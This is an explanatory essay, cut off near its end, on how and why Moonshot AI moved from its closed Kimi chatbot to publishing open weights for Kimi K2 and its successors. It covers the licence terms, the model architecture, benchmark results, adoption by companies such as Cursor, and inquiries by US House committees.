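# Moonshot AI's shift from the closed Kimi chatbot to the open-weight Kimi K2

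## The closed Kimi chatbot, 2023 to mid-2025

Moonshot AI is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist, founded it in Beijing in March 2023 with three fellow alumni of Tsinghua University. That October it launched Kimi, a chatbot which shares Yang's English name. For about two years Moonshot did not release the main models behind Kimi. In July 2025 it put its new flagship, Kimi K2, online for anyone to download, and it did the same with later flagships, including Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot gave these models away even though training models is one of its largest costs.

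Moonshot began to publish the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the maker's app or its API, a paid interface for other companies' software. A Reuters report carried by RTHK (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that users can download, run and customise. Open source in the strict sense requires more, including enough information about the training data and code for others to rebuild the system. K2 does not meet this standard, as *Born To Be Agentic*, a description of the model from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its training data and specific training methods as undisclosed. Journalists and Moonshot itself still often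 write "open source" when they mean open weights.

### A consumer product with a long memory

According to The Wire China, Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, worked at Google and Meta, and published XLNet, a paper on training language models that has more than 10,000 citations. Yang told Tencent News in February 2024 that a calculation made in the United States a year earlier had put the cost of entry at $100 million or more, to be raised within months. Moonshot raised nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) in two rounds in 2023. In February 2024 Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion that valued the company, which then had about 80 people, at roughly $2.5 billion. Tencent invested that August at a valuation of $3.3 billion.

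The company spent the money on one main product, Kimi. By Yang's account, Moonshot chose consumers from the start, while other Chinese start-ups looked for business customers. It marketed Kimi on its context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Kimi accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at launch, and in March 2024 Moonshot claimed 2 million, enough for several long novels. Users asked it to explain English-language papers or to screen fifty CVs against a job description, a use Yang said the company had not thought to test.

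The upgrade drew so much traffic that Kimi went down for two days, and Moonshot apologised. Visits to Kimi's website and app quadrupled to 12.6 million in March 2024, according to figures from the tracking site AIcpb cited in TechNode's *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's ERNIE Bot* (2024). Kimi ranked second in China, 2.29 million visits behind Baidu.

Very little of this produced income. Kimi was free, but from May 2024 users could pay for priority at busy times, in six tiers from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan (about $55) for a year. In February 2025, *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025) described Kimi as a free app with no paid plans, so the tiers had either ended or were too minor for the reporter to notice. Yang expected to make money later by charging for completed tasks and by advertising inside conversations.

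### Yang's case for staying closed

Yang explained the reasoning in two long interviews in February 2024, one with Tencent News and one with the technology publication Overseas Unicorn. Yang described context as the memory of a new kind of computer, and said that progress in language models had mostly come from lengthening it. The methods of a decade earlier could handle a handful of words, the first transformers (the design behind today's models) a few thousand, and Kimi hundreds of thousands. Yang argued that a model that could hold a user's whole history could use it to suit that user without separate retraining. Yang thought this kind of personalisation would be the lasting value of an AI product, and that rivals could not copy it.

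The second part of Yang's argument was about data. Yang held that better base models still mattered far more than user data, partly because each new generation of model made the data gathered with the last one nearly useless. But training text was running short, and Yang expected the advantage to shift to whoever had the most users. Yang's example was image generation, where Midjourney, a closed service, learned from what its users did. Stable Diffusion, whose makers had published it, was in what Yang called an awkward position, because its users were scattered and it could improve only through a better base model. On this view, a company that publishes a model loses its users' feedback as well as licence fees, because those users go elsewhere.

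When Tencent News then asked directly about open models, Yang replied that they were behind closed ones and seemed unlikely to catch up. He argued that volunteers could improve ordinary open-source software, but few outsiders had the computing power to test a change to a large model, so talent and capital would concentrate around closed developers. For a company with a leading model, he said, open-sourcing it was "most likely unreasonable". He expected open releases to come from laggards, or from firms releasing small models to disrupt the market, since those models were worth nothing to them anyway.

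However, *Moonshot AI's Founder*, in the newsletter aiproem, paraphrases a podcast from around the same time in which Yang favoured open source as a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Someone can hold both views, since the podcast remark was about what would be good for society and the Tencent answer was about what a leading company should do with its own model. The Tencent answer is the better guide to what Moonshot did in 2024, though it has a condition that later mattered, which is that it applies to a company that is ahead.

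In November 2024 Yang was still committed to the chatbot. Moonshot was winding down two products for markets abroad, a role-playing app and a music-video generator, and Yang named user retention as the company's core task. aiproem interprets the cuts as a retreat from consumer ambitions in favour of model development, but Yang said a small company should focus on doing one product well, which for Moonshot was Kimi.

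### Bought users and a falling rank

By then Moonshot was spending heavily to grow. Jiang's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads* reported that the analytics firm AppGrowing put Moonshot's advertising at 150 million yuan (about $21 million) in the third quarter of 2024, second only to the 200 million spent by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AppGrowing infers such figures from platforms' earnings and advertising prices and offers them "for reference" only. zhangxinyue gives 199 million yuan for October alone, more than the estimate for the whole previous quarter. Different methods may explain part of that jump, but *Moonshot AI*, by the research firm Sacra, gives roughly $100 million for the year, which is at least the same order of magnitude.

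Acquiring users was also getting more expensive. Investors had earlier estimated the average cost at 12 to 13 yuan per user, but TMTPost (2024) reports that by 2024 it was at least 30 yuan on the video site Bilibili. At that rate, October's budget would have paid for six to seven million new users, nearly all of whom would have used Kimi for free.

Estimates of how many users the money brought differ. China Daily (2025) reported that monthly users rose a hundredfold in 2024, to over 36 million by October, a number that Yang also gave. Peng reported in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, for the business news service Yicai, that the data firm QuestMobile found only about 22 million in November. QuestMobile's figure is for apps, and Moonshot's may include the website too. By QuestMobile's count, Kimi was second in China, far behind ByteDance's chatbot Doubao,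 which had 56 million users, double its total in June. ByteDance had vastly more money and could promote Doubao through its own video platforms. Kimi was therefore already losing ground to Doubao before DeepSeek became a major rival.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and R1 came close to the best American one at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek also published the weights. The release affected the industry worldwide and was awkward for Moonshot, because a free download from a domestic competitor now matched Moonshot's closed models. AIcpb had ranked Kimi third in China by monthly users in August 2024. By June 2025 it had fallen to seventh, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025), which links the fall to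 DeepSeek.

I would not put all of it down to R1, since Moonshot stopped buying users in the same period.

In mid-February 2025, Moonshot suspended advertising on several Android channels and stopped working with outside advertising platforms, according to TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Slashes Marketing Budget Amid DeepSeek Competition* (2025). Accounts of the reason differ. Zhangxinyue's sources said that excitement over DeepSeek was bringing Kimi new users without advertising. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* reported a vaguer explanation from inside the company, "external factors and internal strategic changes". Any such free growth did not last long enough for Kimi to keep its rank. Most of the other leading Chinese start-ups cut their advertising at about the same time.

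Kimi could also have fallen in rank without losing users. The Wire China reported that AIcpb counted 50 million Kimi users worldwide in August 2025, a month after K2 came out. That figure is weak evidence about the low point in June, but it is consistent with Kimi keeping its users while its rivals grew faster.

### A published method, then small published models

Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Its researchers submitted a technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), two days later. They trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted a problem, wrote out its reasoning, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then made the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Moonshot's experience with long context was useful here because the model could reason across up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a short word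 or part of one). To save computing power, the system resumed long, unfinished attempts instead of restarting them.

The report is detailed. It explains, for example, that models trained this way tend to ramble, so the researchers compared several answers to the same problem and adjusted the reward by length. Correct answers gained up to half a point for being short and lost up to half a point for being long. Wrong answers could lose points for being long but couldn't gain any for being short. *Kimi k1.5* reports that the model scored 77.5 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 74.4 for OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time.

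Competitors could learn a lot from this, but they could not run the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) describes k1.5 as a free service that required sign-up. DeepBenchmark, a reference site, lists the model's licence as proprietary in *Kimi-k1.5*. K1.5 is also missing from the model families on Moonshot AI's *Moonlight-A3B* page at Hugging Face, the site where developers usually download models. The Wire China defines "closed-source" as keeping the training method secret. By that definition k1.5 was already fairly open, which is a good reason to judge openness by whether the weights were available instead.

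Moonshot AI released its first weights about a month later. The upload history of *Moonlight-16B-A3B* points to 22 or 23 February 2025, within a week of the news about advertising. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (3 billion of 16 billion). Moonshot released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice is kept.

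Moonshot AI used Moonlight to demonstrate its version of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The company reported that this version needed about 52% of the usual computation to reach comparable performance. It published the code, the finished model and intermediate versions for other researchers to study. It also gave Moonlight the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so that software already written for DeepSeek's model could run it.

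None of this threatened the Kimi chatbot. Moonlight could handle only 8,000 tokens of context, while the chatbot's appeal was that it could read millions of characters. Moonlight was the kind of release Yang had allowed for in 2024, a small model with little commercial value of its own. K2 would be about sixty times larger, with a trillion parameters.

Kimi-VL, a small model that reads images as well as text, came next. Its technical report was out by May 2025, when *G1* (2025), a paper on training such models, cited it. For a later comparison, *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), researchers ran Kimi-VL on their own hardware but had to send each question for GPT-4o and Claude to a company's servers. Until July 2025, anyone who wanted to use Moonshot's best model also had to send their questions to the company's servers.

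## Kimi K2 in July 2025: the release, the licence and the reasons given

On 11 July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in two versions. Kimi-K2-Base is the model after its main round of training on text, and it suits developers who want to train it further. Kimi-K2-Instruct also went through post-training, which gives a base model particular skills. Moonshot built it mainly for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing code and running it. From the same day anyone could use K2 for free in the Kimi chatbot, according to Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K2* (2025).

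K2's files took up 958.52 gigabytes. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a note from the day of release, Willison (2025) thought K2 might be the largest open-weight model yet. Hugging Face's *5 Things You Need to Know About Moonshot AI and Kimi K2* gives its context length as 128,000 tokens. The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025) estimates that a token is about one Chinese character, so K2 could take in less text than Kimi could at its launch in 2023. An update in September raised the limit to 256,000 tokens, but long documents were no longer the main selling point.

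### What Moonshot kept back

Moonshot published no training data. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report released later in July, puts the amount at 15.5 trillion tokens and gives the broad categories as web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, but does not list the sources. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades the openness of AI models, records in its *Kimi K2* entry that code is available for parts of the training, such as the optimiser, but not for the whole process.

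Outsiders could still learn much of the method. High-quality text is running short, so the team used a language model to rephrase some of what it had. In one test, an early version of K2 trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text correctly answered 23.76% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. When it was trained once on each of ten different rephrasings of that text instead, it got 28.94% right.

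The report also explains how Moonshot adapted Muon, the optimiser it had tested on Moonlight, to a much larger model. A language model has components called attention heads, which score how relevant tokens are to one another by multiplying a "query" from one token by a "key" from another. In a trial run on a model with 53 billion parameters, these scores passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. The team's fix, called QK-Clip, checks the highest score *S* in each head after every training step. If *S* is above 100, it shrinks that head's query and key weights so that their product is multiplied by 100/*S*. With a score of 400, for example, halving both sets of weights brings the score back to 100. The Kimi Team reports that K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its error.

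### Why other companies could run it

K2, like Moonlight, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 384 "experts", or blocks of parameters. For each token, the model selects eight experts in each of these layers and also uses one that is always active. It therefore uses about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, roughly 3%, for each token.

A host still has to keep all the weights in memory, which rules out an ordinary home computer. But each token takes only about as much computation as it would with a 32-billion-parameter model, and many customers can share one copy of the weights. This suits inference providers, companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it.

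The architecture closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, with more experts and fewer attention heads:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Both changes came from experiments. The Kimi Team found that adding experts improved the model even when the number in use stayed the same. Doubling the attention heads reduced the model's error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have raised the computation needed to run K2 on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. Agents often work with long texts, so Moonshot chose the smaller number of heads.

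Moonshot otherwise kept DeepSeek's architecture. *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay on the forum The Motte, quotes a team member as saying that the company tried many alternatives and found none that clearly beat it. As with Moonlight, this made the model easier to host, since many hosts already ran DeepSeek's models. The launch page recommended four existing programs for serving K2.

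Moonshot's own API was cheap. Zvi's blog post *Kimi K2* gives the launch prices as $0.60 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million of output. Input that the system had recently processed and stored cost $0.15 per million, which some reports, including Hugging Face's, gave as the general input price. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a popular model for programming, cost $3 and $15, according to KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment?"*. A coding job with two million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would have cost $1.70 on K2 and $9 on Claude.

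K2 was good enough at programming for that comparison to matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects, it fixed 65.8% at the first attempt, against 38.8% for DeepSeek-V3. On LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming contests, it scored 53.7%, against 44.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Moonshot compared K2 only with models that, like K2, answer without first reasoning at length, which left out the strongest systems of the time. Even Moonshot's own k1.5 had done better on the AIME mathematics competition, scoring 77.5 against K2's 69.6 on the 2024 problems. K2 also scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3, one of its peers, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where it got 4.7%.

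### The modified MIT licence

Moonshot had released Moonlight under the plain MIT licence. For K2 it added one paragraph to that licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces. The added paragraph applies to commercial products or services with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that uses K2 in such a product or service must "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on the user interface.

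The thresholds apply to the product, so a very large company could use K2 in a small service without displaying the name. Training K2 further does not remove the duty, because the clause also covers derivative works. Users don't have to pay a fee or ask permission. An inference provider can also sell access to K2, compete directly with Moonshot's own API and keep all the revenue. The licence for Kimi K3 would restrict this a year later.

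Critics object to calling this licence open source because it puts an extra duty on successful companies, whereas open-source licences normally offer everyone the same terms. Willison (2025) called it "not quite open source" in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a note on a later model under the same licence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar objection in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, though he called the clause "somewhat annoying, but technically easy to comply with". He considered K2's terms more permissive than those of Llama 4, the leading American open-weight model.

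The display clause makes no difference to most developers, who will never come near the thresholds. The missing training data is the more serious objection, at least for researchers, who cannot check what K2 learned from or repeat the training without it. One criterion in the European index is whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including the data and the training code. An unmodified MIT licence on the weights alone would not have met that standard.

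However, the clause gives some indication of what Moonshot wanted, because the company asked its largest users for publicity rather than money.

### The first two weeks

K2 became the top trending model on Hugging Face in less than 24 hours. aiproem reports more than 100,000 downloads there within 48 hours. That figure is plausible, but I would treat it as approximate because the same passage makes the implausible claim that visits to Kimi's website rose by 3.6 billion over those two days. Downloads also don't measure how many people ran the model.

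Better evidence of use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Interconnects reported within about a week that K2 had overtaken in usage there Grok 4, the new flagship of Elon Musk's company xAI. On LMArena, where users vote between answers from different models, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on 17 July, after just over 3,000 votes. Zvi thought it plausibly the best model for creative writing, though not the best overall. *fast-following the Moonshot* praised its terse style but found that it made up facts far more often than the leading models.

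The phrase "another DeepSeek moment" soon caught on, and *Nature* used it in a headline on 24 July (Gibney, 2025). Lambert expected a shock like the one DeepSeek's R1 had caused, but slower. R1 had been the first model to show its reasoning to ordinary users, and by July people already knew that a strong model could be cheap to train.

On the day K2 came out, OpenAI postponed the release of its own open-weight model, citing safety testing. Many people attributed the delay to K2, but someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this was very likely untrue.

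### An engineer explains the decision

The fullest explanation from inside Moonshot is a personal blog post, "写在 Kimi K2 发布之后：再也不仅仅是 ChatBot" ("After the release of Kimi K2: no longer just a chatbot"). Kellogg linked to it on 13 July and quoted parts in English in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*. Justin Wong, an algorithm engineer on the Kimi team, almost certainly wrote the post, since KrASIA attributes one with the same argument to him.

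Wong's first reason was reputation. A closed K2 would have attracted much less attention, and people might have criticised it even if it was good, as Wong thought had happened to Grok 4. The version in *fast-following the Moonshot* says it would have had 5% of the buzz. Kellogg's version doesn't include that figure, so it may have been added in translation.

The second reason was outside help. Within 24 hours, volunteers had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and produced a 4-bit version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. Wong wrote that Moonshot's small team could not have done this work itself.

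The third reason, which Wong considered the most important, was that publishing the weights would force Moonshot to build a better model, because other people could run the same model and check whether it performed as promised. Users of a closed chatbot cannot see what produces its answers, and Wong had heard of large companies that combined dozens of models with hundreds of rules for choosing between them. That can make a good product, but Wong thought it led away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can. Wong also thought a start-up taking this approach would lose to companies with enough staff to refine every detail of the product.

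Some results on the launch page show how this works. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, K2 scored 30.0% with Moonshot's in-house software around it and 25.0% with Terminus, a publicly available alternative. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 65.8% to 71.6% when Moonshot generated several answers and used an internal scoring model to choose the best. Outsiders with only the weights could expect to match only the lower figures. Still, Moonshot could have decided to build one strong model and kept it closed, so publishing the weights mainly made it harder to abandon that decision.

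Wong wrote the post after the launch, when the attention and the volunteers' work were already visible, so it may make the plan look neater than it was. The post is more useful on events earlier in the year. After Moonshot stopped advertising, the app appeared on the second page of results for "kimi" in many Chinese app stores, and Apple's store recommended Doubao instead. Many at Moonshot admired DeepSeek's success and saw it as proof that a strong model was the best marketing. One translation reads, "Only regret: we weren't the ones who walked it." At an internal review Wong proposed drastic changes, and Yang went further, ending work on the k1 series and putting all resources into K2 and its successors.

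Yang said much less about openness that summer. The Wire China quotes an interview in which he said K2's main advance was getting more intelligence out of each piece of data. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarises a ninety-minute interview, apparently from the same period, in which he argued that high-quality data was growing too slowly, that Muon made each piece of data worth about two, and that models should learn by acting on the world as well as by thinking. None of these remarks explains why Moonshot published the weights. Wong's post is therefore the best statement of the reasons from that time, although it is one employee's view and the founders did not answer questions about the choice until November.

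None of this addresses Yang's 2024 argument that a company that publishes its model loses feedback from users who go elsewhere, though Wong joked that if someone built a better product on K2, the right response would be to harangue Moonshot's own product team.

### How outsiders explained it

Outside observers most often cite DeepSeek's influence to explain why Moonshot released open-weight models. The Wire China reports that Moonshot began publishing its models after DeepSeek's rise. It quotes Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher who studies Chinese technology, as saying that once a leading company has done something, "it's safer to follow that path than to not". KrASIA makes the stronger claim that start-ups had to either publish their models and solve hard problems or step aside.

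The timing supports this explanation well. Moonshot released its first weights about a month after R1 and its flagship within six months of it. Wong's account of the internal review also supports it. Other companies moved to open models too. Hugging Face notes that Baidu, long an opponent of open models, published its Ernie model before K2 came out, and by September all four of the other start-ups The Wire China had profiled were making open models.

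DeepSeek's example does not fully explain why Moonshot had so little to lose. Kimi's lost standing is also part of the explanation. Reuters presented K2 as an attempt to win back a market position, but that cannot be the whole motive. People who wanted a chatbot had no use for a terabyte of weights, and Moonshot could have offered them K2 in the app without publishing it. KrASIA also reports that traffic to Kimi's web app had already recovered by 30% in June, before K2 came out. Still, Moonshot had stopped paying to acquire users and needed another way to get noticed, and DeepSeek had just shown with R1 that a free model could bring more publicity than advertising. This fits Wong's point about reputation.

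It also fits Yang's 2024 view that open releases would come from companies that were behind. By 2025 Moonshot was behind. Yang could have published K2 without changing his view of the incentives, but he would have had to give up his prediction that open models were unlikely to catch up.

Moonshot may also have wanted to attract developers abroad. Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, wrote that the company was looking for fresh attention in the global market and an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek. Moonshot had made its API compatible with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers could switch with few changes to their software. Open weights also let foreign companies that did not want to send their data to Beijing use K2 through a host in their own country. Seeking developers abroad would be consistent with Moonshot's closure of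 its overseas consumer apps the year before, because selling to developers needs far less marketing.

Two later events may have helped K2 but cannot have caused its release. At a conference in Shanghai in late July, the Chinese government endorsed spreading AI technology, and aiproem afterwards described open source as a movement now driven from the top. In September 2025, Anthropic barred sales to Chinese companies, and Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, expected K2 to gain customers as a result.

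Moonshot may also have wanted to use other companies' computers. In its first days, K2 drew more requests than Moonshot could handle well, and KrASIA reports that users filled forums with complaints about the slow API. Groq, an American inference provider, was soon running the model at nearly 300 tokens a second. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues, in the case of Kimi K3, that outside computing power can give a developer an advantage. That would have been a good reason to publish K2 as well, but the only outside help Wong's post describes is with software. Moonshot received no licence fee for the requests Groq handled.

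## Kimi K2 Thinking and the use of the K2 models by other companies

On 6 November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the trillion-parameter K2, under the same modified MIT licence. Its main new capability was alternating between reasoning and tool calls. In a tool call, a model sends a request to another program, such as a search engine, and reads the result. K2 Thinking reasons about each result before making the next call, and Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 calls in a row this way. In Moonshot's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, the team says this alternation was one of the hard parts of the project.

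The new model was also easier to host. K2 stored each parameter in about eight bits, while K2 Thinking stores most of them in four, which leaves only sixteen possible values for each stored number. Rounding a finished model this coarsely usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Moonshot instead applied the rounding during training, so the model could adjust to it. The files shrank from about a terabyte to 594 gigabytes, which Willison noted would make the model cheaper and faster to run. Awni Hannun, a developer of Apple's MLX software, soon ran it on two Mac Studio desktop computers at about 15 tokens a second.

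Moonshot's own tests put K2 Thinking ahead of the leading American models of the day at research tasks with tools, but not at programming:

| Test (score in %) | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 44.9 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.2 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
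| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 83.1 | 87.0 | 64.0 |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured K2 Thinking at 93% on a simulated customer-service job, the highest score it had recorded for any model. *Kimi Kimi on the Wall* (Xu, 2025) reports that the firm also ranked it as the most capable open-weight model. The comparison with closed models soon became outdated because OpenAI released GPT-5.1 six days after K2 Thinking came out.

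Kimi K2 Thinking's weakness was that it used many tokens. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model used 140 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 Exp used 62 million. The tests cost $356 to run on K2 Thinking, $913 on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and $41 on DeepSeek. K2 Thinking cost nearly nine times as much as DeepSeek because it used more than twice as many tokens and each token cost more.

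### The founders take questions

Yang and colleagues answered users' questions on Reddit a few days after the release. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, reports that Yang said Moonshot would keep its open-source strategy. Lv describes that strategy as one of three ways the company hoped to stand out, alongside new model architecture and cost control. This commercial reason is similar to Wong's point about reputation in July but much less specific. Moonshot's recap of the session covers speed, image input, writing style and plans for K3, but does not mention open weights.

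Yang committed Moonshot to open source for the near future, but that did not settle what "open source" would allow. Moonshot could keep publishing weights and still tighten the licence, as it did with K3.

The company had moved far from the long-context chatbot it began with. When a user asked for a context of a million tokens, the team replied that it had built one before but that it was too expensive to serve.

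CNBC quoted an unnamed source as saying that K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, less than the figures reported for DeepSeek-V3. Asked about the cost, Yang replied that this "is not an official number", and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments".

By a rough calculation, $4.6 million is plausible for one successful training run of the underlying K2 model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K2's 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team said it trained on Nvidia's H800 chips. At 40% of their top speed, this would take about 2.1 million chip-hours and cost about $4.3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A figure for that run alone would leave out salaries, failed attempts and smaller trial models, which is consistent with Yang's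 objection.

### Composer 2 and the missing name

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. It built the model by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, nearly as many as it had used to train the original. K2.5 could work from images as well as text. It could also split a job among up to 100 copies of itself running in parallel, which Moonshot said made some tasks up to 4.5 times faster. K2.6 followed in April. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, Moonshot released K2.7 Code, a programming model, in June and claimed that it used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6.

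In March 2026 the San Francisco company Anysphere, which makes the well-known AI coding program Cursor, launched Composer 2, a coding model built on K2.5. Anysphere said the model performed on a par with leading American systems at a lower cost. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the company disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi. By then the origin was already public. The investor Tunguz wrote that a developer had discovered it within hours of the launch.

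In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American inference provider, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Moonshot's praise did not settle whether Cursor had complied with the licence. K2.5 came with the same clause as K2, except that the name to display was now "Kimi K2.5", and the clause still applied after Cursor's further training. By Tunguz's count, Cursor had over a million daily users, far below the threshold of 100 million a month. But it very probably exceeded the other threshold, $20 million in monthly revenue, since Tunguz described it as a $50 billion company. If so, the public licence required Cursor to display the name prominently, which would have told users about the model before a developer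 discovered it.

The most likely explanation is that the partnership had its own terms. A copyright holder can grant a customer different terms from those in the public licence. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it waived the display requirement or Moonshot chose not to enforce it. The first real test of the clause is therefore weak evidence of how Moonshot would treat a company with no such agreement. In November, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* had suggested that the clause might reflect a worry about American companies using Chinese models without disclosing it, which is close to what happened four months later.

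Cursor gained a strong base model without paying to train one. Tunguz attributes its choice to the age of K2.5, which was eight weeks old, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, a leading American open-weight model, was eight months old. Tunguz also gives the price as one-eighth that of the best models, but the source note compares Moonshot's input price for K2.5 with Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5, so the figure is not a price for Composer 2.

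Cursor also needed the weights, or a host that had them. According to Moonshot's statement, Cursor continued K2.5's pretraining and then did a large amount of reinforcement learning. Both steps change the model's weights. A customer of an ordinary closed API cannot do this, although the maker of a closed model could privately agree to it.

Moonshot's gain in publicity is clearer than any financial gain. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX would later buy Cursor, replied to the news with "Yeah, it's Kimi 2.5". Cathay Capital, an investor in Moonshot, now quotes the remark in its promotion. Any payment to Moonshot from Cursor or Fireworks remains private. The licence did not require one, and the work ran on Fireworks' computers rather than Moonshot's.

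### Other users and the 30% figure

DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, used K2.6 to review code. Its co-founder Andy Fang said in July 2026 that an internal system sent harder tasks to an American model and lower-level work to Kimi. DoorDash reported that this arrangement scored higher on the company's own coding test and cost less than its previous one, which used two Claude models. The result shows that K2.6 was good enough for routine work, but it does not show that K2.6 was better than Claude, because an American model still handled the harder tasks.

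Thinking Machines, an American AI start-up, used K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its own model, Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation.

Other companies probably used Kimi without saying so publicly. Xu wrote in November 2025 that many start-ups had admitted only in private to using Chinese models, because few wanted to be drawn into the rivalry between the two countries. Xu did not say how many used Kimi.

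The best-known statistic on the adoption of Chinese models is that they grew from an estimated 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, as two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives wrote in April 2026. Tunguz gives almost the same numbers and traces them to a study by the marketplace OpenRouter. The figures almost certainly describe only tokens passing through OpenRouter, which handles a small part of the world's AI use and attracts developers willing to switch models to save money. Enterprise DNA, citing a CNBC report, says Chinese models' share of tokens on American developer platforms was above 30% every week from early February to early July 2026 and peaked at 46%.

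All these figures combine Kimi with DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and others. K2 overtook Grok 4 on OpenRouter in July 2025, but Lv's list of Chinese models in OpenRouter's top 20 in early November does not include it.

### Questions from Congress

Composer 2 also drew political attention. On 29 April 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation with letters to Anysphere and to Airbnb, which used Qwen for customer service. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the chairmen asked how the companies chose their models and what contact they had with the Chinese developers.

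The chairmen's main complaint about Moonshot was distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes Moonshot as one of the companies "publicly implicated" in large campaigns to copy American models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. In the chairmen's view, Cursor's low costs depended partly on research that American companies had paid for.

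The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) then wrote to DoorDash on 31 July, asking for a list of every Chinese model the company had tried since January 2025, its security tests of K2.6, and monthly figures for requests, tokens and costs. The chairmen accepted that open weights can reduce some risks, because a company can run the model on computers it controls. They also wrote that improper distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code. They were still concerned that a user who can inspect where a model runs cannot inspect how its maker trained it, and might have to replace it suddenly if the government imposed sanctions.

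That risk has already affected Moonshot's most prominent American user. Faisal (2026) reported in November, in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, that Anysphere had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Low switching costs helped Kimi get into American products, and they also make it easy to remove.

### Revenue from March to June 2026

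Moonshot's income rose quickly in the months after K2.5. The usual measure is ARR, a yearly figure projected from recent income:

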